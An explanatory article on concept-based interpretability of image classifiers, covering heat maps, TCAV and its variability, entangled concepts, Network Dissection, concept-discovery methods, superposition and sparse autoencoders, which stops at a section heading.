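# Concept-based explanations of neural networks, and how they connect to human intuition and symbolic reasoning

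## What is a concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output through properties that people recognise and can usually name, such as "striped" or "hooked beak". The approach belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Many methods in that field instead use the raw input, for example by scoring the importance of each pixel in a photograph. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) object that such scores may be at the wrong level of abstraction, because people sort similar examples into groups and think in terms of those groups.

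### Inside an image classifier

A neural network that identifies bird species from photographs receives each photograph as numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, becomes about 150,000 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple fixed operation to each sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer produces one score per species, and the species with the highest score is the network's answer. The multipliers in these sums are called weights, and a network usually has millions of them.

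The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. For each training photograph, the computer compares the network's scores with the correct species and calculates a gradient, which gives how fast the error would rise or fall as each weight increases. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. No one specifies what a middle layer should respond to. If part of the network comes to respond to beaks, that is because doing so lowered the error, and nothing in the trained network labels that part as a beak detector.

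A layer's activations for a photograph are the numbers it produces when the network processes that photograph. A layer with 512 units produces a list of 512 numbers, which gives the photograph's position in a space with 512 axes. A direction in this space is also a list of 512 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products measures how far the photograph lies along that direction.

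Directions matter because a property may be spread across several units. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe work in which a weighted combination of units represented a concept better than any one unit alone. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, a direction that separates examples of a concept from other examples, and tested how well such directions separated the examples at each layer. Directions for colours worked well throughout the network, while those for more abstract concepts, such as objects, worked better in the later layers.

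### What a heat map leaves out

A very common kind of explanation uses the same calculus as training. With the weights held fixed, the gradient $\partial s_k / \partial x_p$ measures how fast the score $s_k$ for species $k$ changes when pixel $x_p$ changes a little. Colouring every pixel by the size of its gradient produces a heat map, also known as a saliency map or attribution map. Other methods calculate the pixel values differently but also produce a heat map.

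Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show a heat map for a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map highlights the head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered. When they split the same prediction into contributions from separate parts of the network, the most relevant feature was the dotted texture, which mainly covers the bird's torso. Someone who saw only the heat map would have thought the head mattered most. In another of their examples, a network estimates age from three faces, and all three maps highlight the eyes. The network responds to large irises for the small child, more visible white of the eye for the young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs for the person over 60.

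Heat maps can be misleading as well as incomplete. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a "Siberian husky" and one for the evidence that it is a "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, which Rudin attributes to the fact that heat maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the class. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite a test in which some gradient-based explanations did not change when researchers randomised the network's weights. Those explanations can hardly be evidence of what the network learned.

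Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from heat maps what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to determine whether each network relied on the object or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. The workers correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The study was small and covered two heat-map methods on an artificial task, so the 52% is limited evidence about other settings. But the task was about as easy as such tasks get, since the object and the caption occupy different parts of the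 picture.

Location still has some value. Rudin grants that a heat map can show which part of an image a classifier ignores, and Achtibat and colleagues draw a separate heat map for each concept.

### Kinds of concept

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as any function that takes an input and returns a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for partial presence. This definition covers nearly every method, as intended, but it also includes functions that would explain nothing, such as one that returns 1 whenever the top left pixel is brighter than the bottom right one.

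In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that a representation is interpretable only to the extent that the particular person receiving it can understand it. They give the example of "intraepithelial", a notion that may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish in one for a patient. A concept in an explanation is therefore a property or thing that a person can recognise and usually name, together with a way of reading it off the network as a number.

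Poeta and colleagues reviewed papers from 2017 to July 2023 and found four kinds of concept in use. The most familiar is the human-defined attribute. Someone chooses an attribute in advance, such as "beak", and collects photographs labelled for it. Its meaning is clear from the start, but the labelling takes a lot of work. The second kind takes less work because an algorithm groups similar images, or parts of images, by their activations. One group might turn out to hold green birds, but a person has to look through it to decide what its members share and name it. The third kind is the prototype, a training example or part of one, such as a particular hooked beak, which the network stores in its weights and compares with new photographs. The newest kind is the text phrase. A language model can supply a phrase such as "a bird with bright feathers", and a vision-language model, which has learned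 from images paired with text, can score how well the phrase fits a photograph.

### Explaining afterwards or building in

We can write any network as two steps, $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h$ turns the photograph $x$ into activations and $g$ turns the activations into scores. To explain a trained network post hoc, we leave it unchanged, look for concepts in its activations, and examine how those concepts relate to the scores. Alternatively, we can design $h$ so that its outputs are the concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts its answer from those alone.

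Rudin argues that people should not use post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. Her reasoning is that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. This argument works well against explanations that use a second, simpler model to stand in for the first. It is weaker against a method that claims only that one property raises one score, because a partial statement can still be true. Kim and colleagues also raise a practical objection, that rebuilding a model is costly for people who already have one that works well.

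Building concepts into a network makes it at most partly transparent. The step from concepts to answer can be a short sum that anyone can check, but an ordinary neural network still computes the concepts from the pixels.

### Three tests that come apart

Any concept-based explanation, whatever method produces it, can be judged on three criteria, and it can meet any two while failing the third. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model's computation uses. Grounding is how well a concept inside the model matches what its name refers to in the world. Usefulness is whether a person understands, predicts or decides better with the explanation than without it.

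Suppose a detector recognises "water" almost perfectly from the bird network's activations. The concept is then grounded, and the explanation "duck, because of the water" helps a person predict the network's answers fairly well, since most ducks in photographs are on water. But the network may calculate its duck score from the bill alone, without using the information about water in its activations. In that case, the person will predict the wrong answer for a duck on a lawn. Lee and colleagues warn that because researchers train such a detector separately from the network, it may pick up a correlation that the network doesn't use.

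A convincing explanation is easily mistaken for a faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, its term for how convincing an explanation is, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences.

Grounding can fail in a model that identifies birds from scores for named parts. The answer depends on these concept scores because the model's design allows no other input to the decision, and a birdwatcher can check the list of parts against a field guide. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) traced such scores back to the pixels and found that the models could make a prediction about a part without visual evidence of that part. One example was "bill shorter than head" for a sparrow. The likely reason is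 that a species' features occur together, so a model can infer the bill from the rest of the bird. The evidence comes from heat maps, which deserve some suspicion, though the question here is at least about location, which is what heat maps show. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) evaluated five bottleneck-type models trained with concept labels and similarly found that models can be highly accurate on both concepts and final answers while their concepts are weakly grounded in the right image regions.

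An explanation can be accurate but too long to be useful. Suppose a model adds up concept scores, each of them well grounded, and the explanation lists every one. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports an average of about 50 concepts behind each class score in such a model and judges it "hardly explainable". Rudin cites an old psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

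### Why rules need concepts

Concepts also interest researchers who want to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which draws conclusions by applying explicit rules to symbols. Lee and colleagues call concepts a "natural link between learning and reasoning" because they can serve as the basic units of complex rules.

A rule such as "if it is a horse and it has stripes, it is a zebra" needs parts that are discrete, reusable and stable in meaning. Classical logic works with true and false, so a network's score of 0.7 for "stripes" has to become one or the other, although some systems reason with degrees or probabilities instead. The same "stripes" must also be usable in a rule about tigers, and must mean the same thing in every picture, or valid reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Pixels are neither reusable nor stable in this way. Pixel 4,017 may show a stripe in one photograph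 and the sky in another, so a rule about its brightness would not work across photographs. A neuro-symbolic model therefore uses a neural network to recognise the concepts and a symbolic part to reason over them.

This division depends on the symbols having meaning, and *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Harnad (1990), is the classic statement of why that is difficult. A symbol system manipulates tokens by their shape alone, and the people who interpret the tokens supply the meaning. Harnad compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each unknown word leads only to more unknown words. He proposes tying a basic set of symbols to perception. Learned detectors pick out the features that reliably distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" names that category. "Stripes" gets its meaning in the same way. "Zebra" can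 then be defined as "horse" and "stripes" together and inherits its grounding from them, so someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one. Harnad suggests using neural networks to learn the detectors. In his account, they provide the connection to objects that a pure symbol system lacks, but a network alone cannot combine the names into structured statements.

Philosophers still disagree about how to frame the symbol grounding problem. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) finds the traditional version unsatisfactory and considers alternatives. Harnad considered it a problem for models of the mind, and saw no reason to require intrinsic meaning in a machine that only has to perform well.

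Explanations bring back a milder version of the problem, because people rely on the names. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that people are likely to assume a symbol means what its name suggests, as it does in ordinary logic programming. In a neuro-symbolic model, the network learns what each symbol responds to, and it can learn a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings that still gives the right answers. For example, a driving model's "red light" symbol might also fire for pedestrians, and the car would still correctly stop.

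## How can we test whether a network uses a concept we name?

To test whether a trained network recognises zebras by their stripes, we have to look for stripes in its activations, which aren't labelled by concept, and then check whether they affect the zebra score. An influential method for doing both is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced together with the concept activation vector (CAV). It works without retraining the network, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's labels.

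### From example images to a score

The analyst first collects a set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a second set of random images. The sets can be small. For one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 images per concept from a search engine. The analyst then runs both sets through the network and records each image's activations at one layer, so that each image becomes a point in that layer's activation space.

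A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary that separates the striped images from the random ones as well as possible. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to this boundary that points towards the striped side, scaled here to length 1. If the boundary also sorts new images correctly, information about stripes can be read from the layer's activations, but the zebra score may not depend on that information.

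To find out, the analyst turns to photographs of zebras. As before, $h$ turns a photograph $x$ into activations and $g$ turns the activations into scores. Let $g_k$ be the score for class $k$, here "zebra", and let $v$ be the CAV. The gradient $\nabla g_k(h(x))$ lists how fast the zebra score changes as each activation increases. Multiplying the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adding the products gives the directional derivative:

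$$S(x) = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \epsilon v) - g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon}$$

This is the rate at which the zebra score changes when the activations move a small step in the striped direction. A gradient heat map uses the same calculus with a pixel in place of a concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which the rate is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

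A score near 1 means a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra photograph, while a score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect.

A CAV can be meaningless, because a classifier will produce some boundary between any two sets of images, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs fitted to pairs of random sets. This is safer than assuming that the random scores average 0.5, although their average is often very close to that.

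The analyst can also replace the random images with images of related concepts, such as dots and meshes when testing for stripes. The resulting relative CAV separates stripes from other textures, which is a finer distinction than whether an image has a texture at all. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two units, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the analyst has five photographs of zebras.

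| Photograph | Gradient | Product with the CAV | Product if the positive gradients shrink a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | (3, −1) | 1.0 | 0.001 |

For the first photograph, the product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Four of the five products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

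In the last column, stripes barely affect the zebra score for four of the photographs and clearly lower it for the fifth. The average product falls from 0.82 to about −0.10, but the TCAV score is still 0.8. The TCAV score measures how often a concept helps but not how much, so a concept with a score of 0.95 may matter less to the network than one with 0.7. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of the effect.

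*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. A strongly positive product then counts as almost 1, a strongly negative one as almost 0, and a product near zero as about one half. $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is, and a very large $\alpha$ reproduces ordinary TCAV. With $\alpha = 1$, the example scores 0.74 before the shrinking and 0.46 after it.

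### Zebras, captions and eye disease

Kim and colleagues first tried TCAV on GoogleNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. They found that stripes mattered for classifying zebras, red for fire engines, and arms for dumbbells. The result for arms fit earlier work, in which an image generated to show what the network associates with dumbbells included an arm holding one. TCAV also found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network on gender labels. At one layer, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the significance test removed it. In all the zebra results that passed the test, "striped" was the most important concept.

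Most of these results match what people would have guessed, so they are plausible, but this doesn't show that they are faithful. The captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers provide better evidence, because testing the four networks on pictures without captions independently checked what each one relied on. Kim and colleagues fitted one CAV to pictures of the object and another to captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the object's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions in training became less reliable, and the object's TCAV score rose too.

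This is good evidence, though it comes from only three classes and the ground truth is approximate, because a network that does well without captions may still use them when they are present.

The heat maps shown to the 50 online workers came from these same networks. For cabs, when the network's training captions had always been right, the workers wrongly rated the caption as more important than the object. The two heat-map methods never both conveyed the right answer. The study compared TCAV scores that the researchers calculated with judgements that untrained people made from heat maps. Nobody in the study looked at TCAV scores, so it shows a weakness of heat maps but doesn't show that people would do better with TCAV. Later user studies gave people concept explanations directly.

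The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade it by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. At level 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At level 1, a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 also scored high, and the network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1. The score suggested a possible cause for a known error. Changing the network and seeing the errors disappear would have confirmed it.

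### Scores that vary from run to run

Each new set of random images gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a TCAV score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, leading an analyst to conclude first that a concept matters and then that it doesn't. They proved that, under mild conditions and with the concept images held fixed, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models agreed with the proof.

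Using more random images did much less to stabilize the TCAV score itself, whose variance stayed roughly the same in most of their experiments as $N$ grew. They attribute this largely to images whose product $S(x)$ is zero or close to it. A better CAV brings the calculated product closer to its true value, but when that value is about zero, its sign is still essentially random, and TCAV counts only the sign. They recommend dividing the available random images among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

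In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues advise against dividing the images because smaller sets give noisier CAVs. Suppose an image's true product is positive and twice its standard deviation when a single CAV uses all the images. If the noise is normally distributed, as their model assumes, that CAV gets the sign right about 98% of the time. Dividing the images into five sets multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$, so each CAV is right only about 81% of the time. Averaging the five scores gives a steadier result, but it is too close to 0.5 because the image contributes 0.81 on average instead of 0.98.

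They recommend training a single CAV on all the images and using a soft vote, so that votes aren't decided by chance. They tested this on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn CAVs per setting. A soft vote tuned to match the average of five runs had the lowest variance of the four methods they compared. The methods ranked the concepts in almost the same order, so the gain is mainly in steadier scores. The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because averaging several runs is sensible with the ordinary score but unnecessary with the soft vote.

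One version of the soft vote has a clear meaning but again ignores the size of the effect. Schnoor and colleagues divide each product by its own standard deviation, $\tau(x) = \sqrt{\nabla g_k^\top \Sigma \nabla g_k}$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the CAV varies between samples. The result, $\Phi(S(x)/\tau(x))$, is the probability that the true product is positive, given the data and their model. But $S(x)$ and $\tau(x)$ are both proportional to the gradient, so their ratio stays the same even if the gradient shrinks a thousandfold. This version therefore measures how certain we can be about the direction of an effect, and an analyst who cares about its size needs a fixed $\alpha$ or the products themselves.

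Repeated runs are also slow. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, another common image classifier, has 100,352 activations, and the equivalent layer in some newer models has more than a million. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) compute the CAV without fitting a classifier. They average the activations of the concept images, subtract the average over all the images, and scale the result to length 1. This was 46.4 times faster on average than fitting the usual classifier. They prove that the two methods give the same direction under strong assumptions, including that the activations in each group are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction. Real activations will rarely meet these assumptions, but in their experiments the two kinds of CAV were similar and led to the same insights. Wenkmann and Garreau tested using the difference between the two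 groups' averages, which gives the same direction as FastCAV. On tabular data, this method gave the steadiest CAVs for any given amount of computing time.

### Layers that disagree

The answer can depend on which layer an analyst tests. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain four simple objects. Because they defined every class by shape, colour and texture, they knew which concepts a correct network had to use. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although shapes could be read from both layers with over 93% accuracy. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, tests at a late layer suggested that stripes have a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while tests at earlier layers suggested that they have no influence.

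Nicolson and colleagues also measured how much layers agree on the direction of a concept's influence, using a score that is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. The score averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs, with even splits in 5.5% and 2.1% of cases. Layers usually agree, but an analyst who tests only one layer can't know whether the others agree with it.

The disagreement comes from the operations between layers. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to a unit whose value is 2 raises its output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to a unit whose value is −3 changes nothing, because −3 and −2 both become 0. The same step at the earlier layer therefore has different effects at the later layer for different images, and no single direction there can match it. Nicolson and colleagues proved that an exact match requires the operations between the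 layers to have a specific form, which trained networks are unlikely to have. They suspect that the two CAVs called "striped" capture different parts of the concept, and they advise testing several layers.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines a concept's CAVs from all layers into one. For each layer, a small network compresses the CAV to a common length. Two more networks bring the compressed CAVs for each concept closer together and merge them, and a decoder turns the result back into a direction for each layer. The usual TCAV steps follow. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogleNet, the standard deviation of the scores across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019.

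The lower variation is weak evidence that the scores are right, because the training procedure directly penalises variation between layers. If the layers respond to different parts of a concept, forcing their scores to agree hides that difference. The new scores also don't always pick out the expected concept. For zebras, "zigzagged" ties with "striped" at 0.597 in one of the three networks that He and colleagues tested, and beats it by 0.628 to 0.600 in another.

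### What the example images bring with them

A CAV can encode anything that the concept images share. If the stripes are always on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues check for this by calculating how much of the CAV's length comes from each region of the image. When a CAV depends on location by accident, they add mirrored copies of the concept images, which made their CAVs more accurate. They also make CAVs depend on location deliberately, to study the network. For a class that required striped triangles on the left of the image, CAVs for stripes on the left and for triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often scored no differently from random CAVs.

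The images without the concept matter too. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested it for visual signs that dermatologists use. With random skin images as the comparison set, the CAVs for these signs sorted new images correctly only 50% to 65% of the time, barely better than guessing. Using comparison images that lacked the sign raised this to between 60% and 75%, but it also made the CAV for "regular vascular structures" more similar to the CAV for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", than to any other. This is probably because both CAVs used the same comparison images, so both mostly pointed away from them.

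Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores for the medical signs. Yet the scores looked convincing, because irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. The problem was visible only in the CAVs' poor accuracy and their similarity to each other, so an analyst should check both before looking at any TCAV score.

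Someone could also exploit this dependence deliberately. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) choose a sign for each class's products, then search for a CAV that produces that sign for as many images as possible. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this shifted the products for three classes in the chosen directions, which drives TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. They present the attack as a worst case and illustrate it with histograms, which show that manipulation is possible but not how reliably it works. Because the attacker must control the CAV, the attack doesn't threaten someone who runs the test honestly, but it could mislead a regulator who receives only a company's finished scores. The attack doesn't require the CAV to separate concept images from others, so a regulator who obtained the images and fitted a new CAV would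 have a good chance of noticing the manipulation.

An older attack slightly alters the concept images instead. When He and colleagues applied it to the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra", the ordinary TCAV score at the attacked layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score from their merged CAV rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the merged CAV's score rose from 0.37 to 0.53, so merging offers only partial protection. They tested only this concept and class.

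### Readable or used

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether its prediction uses that concept. The accuracy of the CAV's classifier tests the first, and the products $S(x)$ test the second. The second test is reliable only if the CAV represents the named concept and nothing else.

Nicolson and colleagues show that a concept irrelevant to a class can still score high for it if the concept is correlated with a relevant one in the data. They trained one network on images in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. Colour is irrelevant to the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" scored high as well, because the example images for "red" were all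 red triangles and the CAV for "red" was similar to the CAV for "triangle". They call such concepts entangled.

The worked example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that a layer's first unit responds to triangles and its second to red, and that the class score depends only on the first, so the gradient is (1, 0) for every image. A pure CAV for "red" would be (0, 1), whose dot product with the gradient is always zero. An entangled CAV of (0.6, 0.8) gives a dot product of 0.6 for every image. The TCAV score for "red" is then 1, the maximum, although red has no effect on the class score. Repeating the test with new random images won't help, because the error is the same every time.

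Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that their second network used red, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This shows that the network could recognise triangles of any colour, but it doesn't quite rule out that it also used red. Every red object in those images was a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would have made no mistakes either. Testing the network on images of striped red squares would help to show whether it used red.

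Researchers can detect or reduce some entanglement. Nicolson and colleagues compare the CAVs of different concepts, since a high similarity between "red" and "triangle" is a warning of entanglement. Kim and colleagues sort other images by how well they match a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV had picked up business suits. Schnoor and colleagues compared birds that have an attribute with birds of the same species that lack it, then averaged over species. They did this so that the direction would reflect the attribute more than the species that usually have it. The resulting scores sometimes differed considerably from those of a CAV fitted to all the birds together. The soft vote can't correct such a difference, because it deals only with random error.

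Changing the input and running the network again gives more direct evidence that it uses a concept, as when Kim and colleagues removed the captions. The change must affect only that concept, which is easy to arrange for a caption but hard for "irregular vascular structures". TCAV needs only example images, which is much of its appeal, but it can test only concepts that someone has thought of. An analyst who tests the second network for "red" but never for "triangle" will report that colour matters. Sparse autoencoders and related methods instead find directions in the network's activations first, and researchers name them afterwards.

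## How can a network's own concepts be found and labelled?

The simplest place to look for a concept that nobody specified is a single neuron, one of the units whose outputs make up a layer's activations. Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017, names neurons by comparing them with images that people have labelled for about 1,200 concepts, in many cases by outlining the exact region. A neuron in a convolutional network, the standard kind of image classifier at the time, responds separately at each position of a coarse grid laid over the image. Network Dissection enlarges this grid to the size of the image and keeps the places where the response exceeds a threshold, set so that the neuron exceeds it at only 0.5% of positions. Let $M(x)$ be the region that remains in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ the region labelled with concept $c$. The neuron's score for the concept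 is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together, with both areas added up over all images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The neuron is labelled with the highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. Suppose a neuron's regions cover 10,000 pixels in total, the dogs in the images also cover 10,000, and 800 pixels belong to both. The score is 800/19,200, or about 0.042, so the neuron counts as a dog detector although 92% of the pixels in its regions aren't part of a dog.

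Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes of the activation space at random, which keeps all the information but mixes the neurons together. Far fewer of the new axes matched a concept, so single neurons lined up with concepts better than arbitrary directions. The main limit was the list of labels, because a neuron that responded to something not on the list got a wrong name or none. Later methods stopped using a list, and many also stopped analysing neurons one at a time.

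### Grouping pieces of images

ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from photographs of one class, such as "basketball". It cuts each photograph into segments at several sizes, enlarges every segment to the network's input size, fills the empty area with grey and records the network's activations. A clustering algorithm then groups segments with similar activations. ACE discards the groups that look accidental and ranks the rest with TCAV, using each group's segments as the concept images. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball.

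Clustering image segments needs no labels, but a piece of jersey on a grey background is unlike any photograph the network saw in training, so its activations may differ from those for a jersey worn by a player. Clustering also puts each segment into exactly one group, even if it shows both a jersey and a hand.

CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, allows mixtures. It collects the activations of many image crops as the rows of a table $A$ and looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to it:

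$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \|A - UW\|^2$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one crop contains. A crop with activations (4, 2, 6) might consist of 2 units of the concept (2, 1, 0) and 3 units of (0, 0, 2). Because no entry in $U$ or $W$ is negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. If a concept still looks like a mixture, CRAFT repeats the factorisation on its crops at an earlier layer. CRAFT measures a concept's importance by varying the amounts in $U$ and calculating how much of the variation in the class score that concept accounts for.

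Both methods work on one class at a time, so they can't show that the network uses the same wheel concept for school buses and for other vehicles. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) also object that CRAFT has to estimate the importance of the parts it extracts, because the network doesn't compute its answer from them, and that the estimate may be unfaithful. Sparse autoencoders, which learn one set of concepts for all classes, have since become more popular. The main argument for them came from a puzzle about single neurons.

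### Cats, cars and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet, which responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Naming the neuron after either one would mislead people, and Network Dissection would do this because it reports only the higher-scoring name.

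The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features, and their directions $w_i$ lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in an image, measuring along its direction gives

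$$f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

where the sum is interference from the other features. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can set the negative ones to zero. When the first two are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition is therefore cheap if features are rare and costly if they are common. In a layer with hundreds of units, many more directions fit in at nearly right angles to each other, which keeps the interference small. But anyone who reads single neurons gets a confusing picture, because in this example all three features change the first unit.

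Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, the simplest of which is a rotation. Two features at right angles to each other fit into two units without interference, but if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes, both units respond to both features.

### Learning a dictionary

If concepts are directions that overlap and don't follow the axes, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for each direction, $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ea + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder adds up the directions $v_i$ in those amounts, $\hat{a} = \sum_i u_i v_i$. Training adjusts $E$, $b$ and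 the directions to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |u_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the sum of the strengths. Without the second term, a large dictionary could reproduce the activations in countless ways, most of them using many directions at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstructing the activations accurately and using few directions. The directions must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

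Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3, 4 and 0 reproduce the activations exactly, and so do strengths of 0, 0 and 5. The penalty on the strengths is $7\lambda$ for the first solution and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the second and describes the image with one concept instead of two. This is desirable if the third direction is a real feature. But the loss depends only on how short and accurate the description is, and the later layers may well use the two units separately.

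Many newer SAEs drop the penalty, which also shrinks the strengths of concepts that are clearly present. Instead, they keep the $k$ largest strengths and set the others to zero. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method to learn one shared dictionary for three existing vision models, plus a private dictionary for each. The shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variation in the models' activations, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. This suggests that the models have much structure in common despite being trained in quite different ways, although the dictionaries' training loss includes a term that rewards agreement between the models, and 40% of the variation remains unexplained.

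*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs also revealed curve detectors missing from the network's known set of neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

### The case that neurons were legible all along

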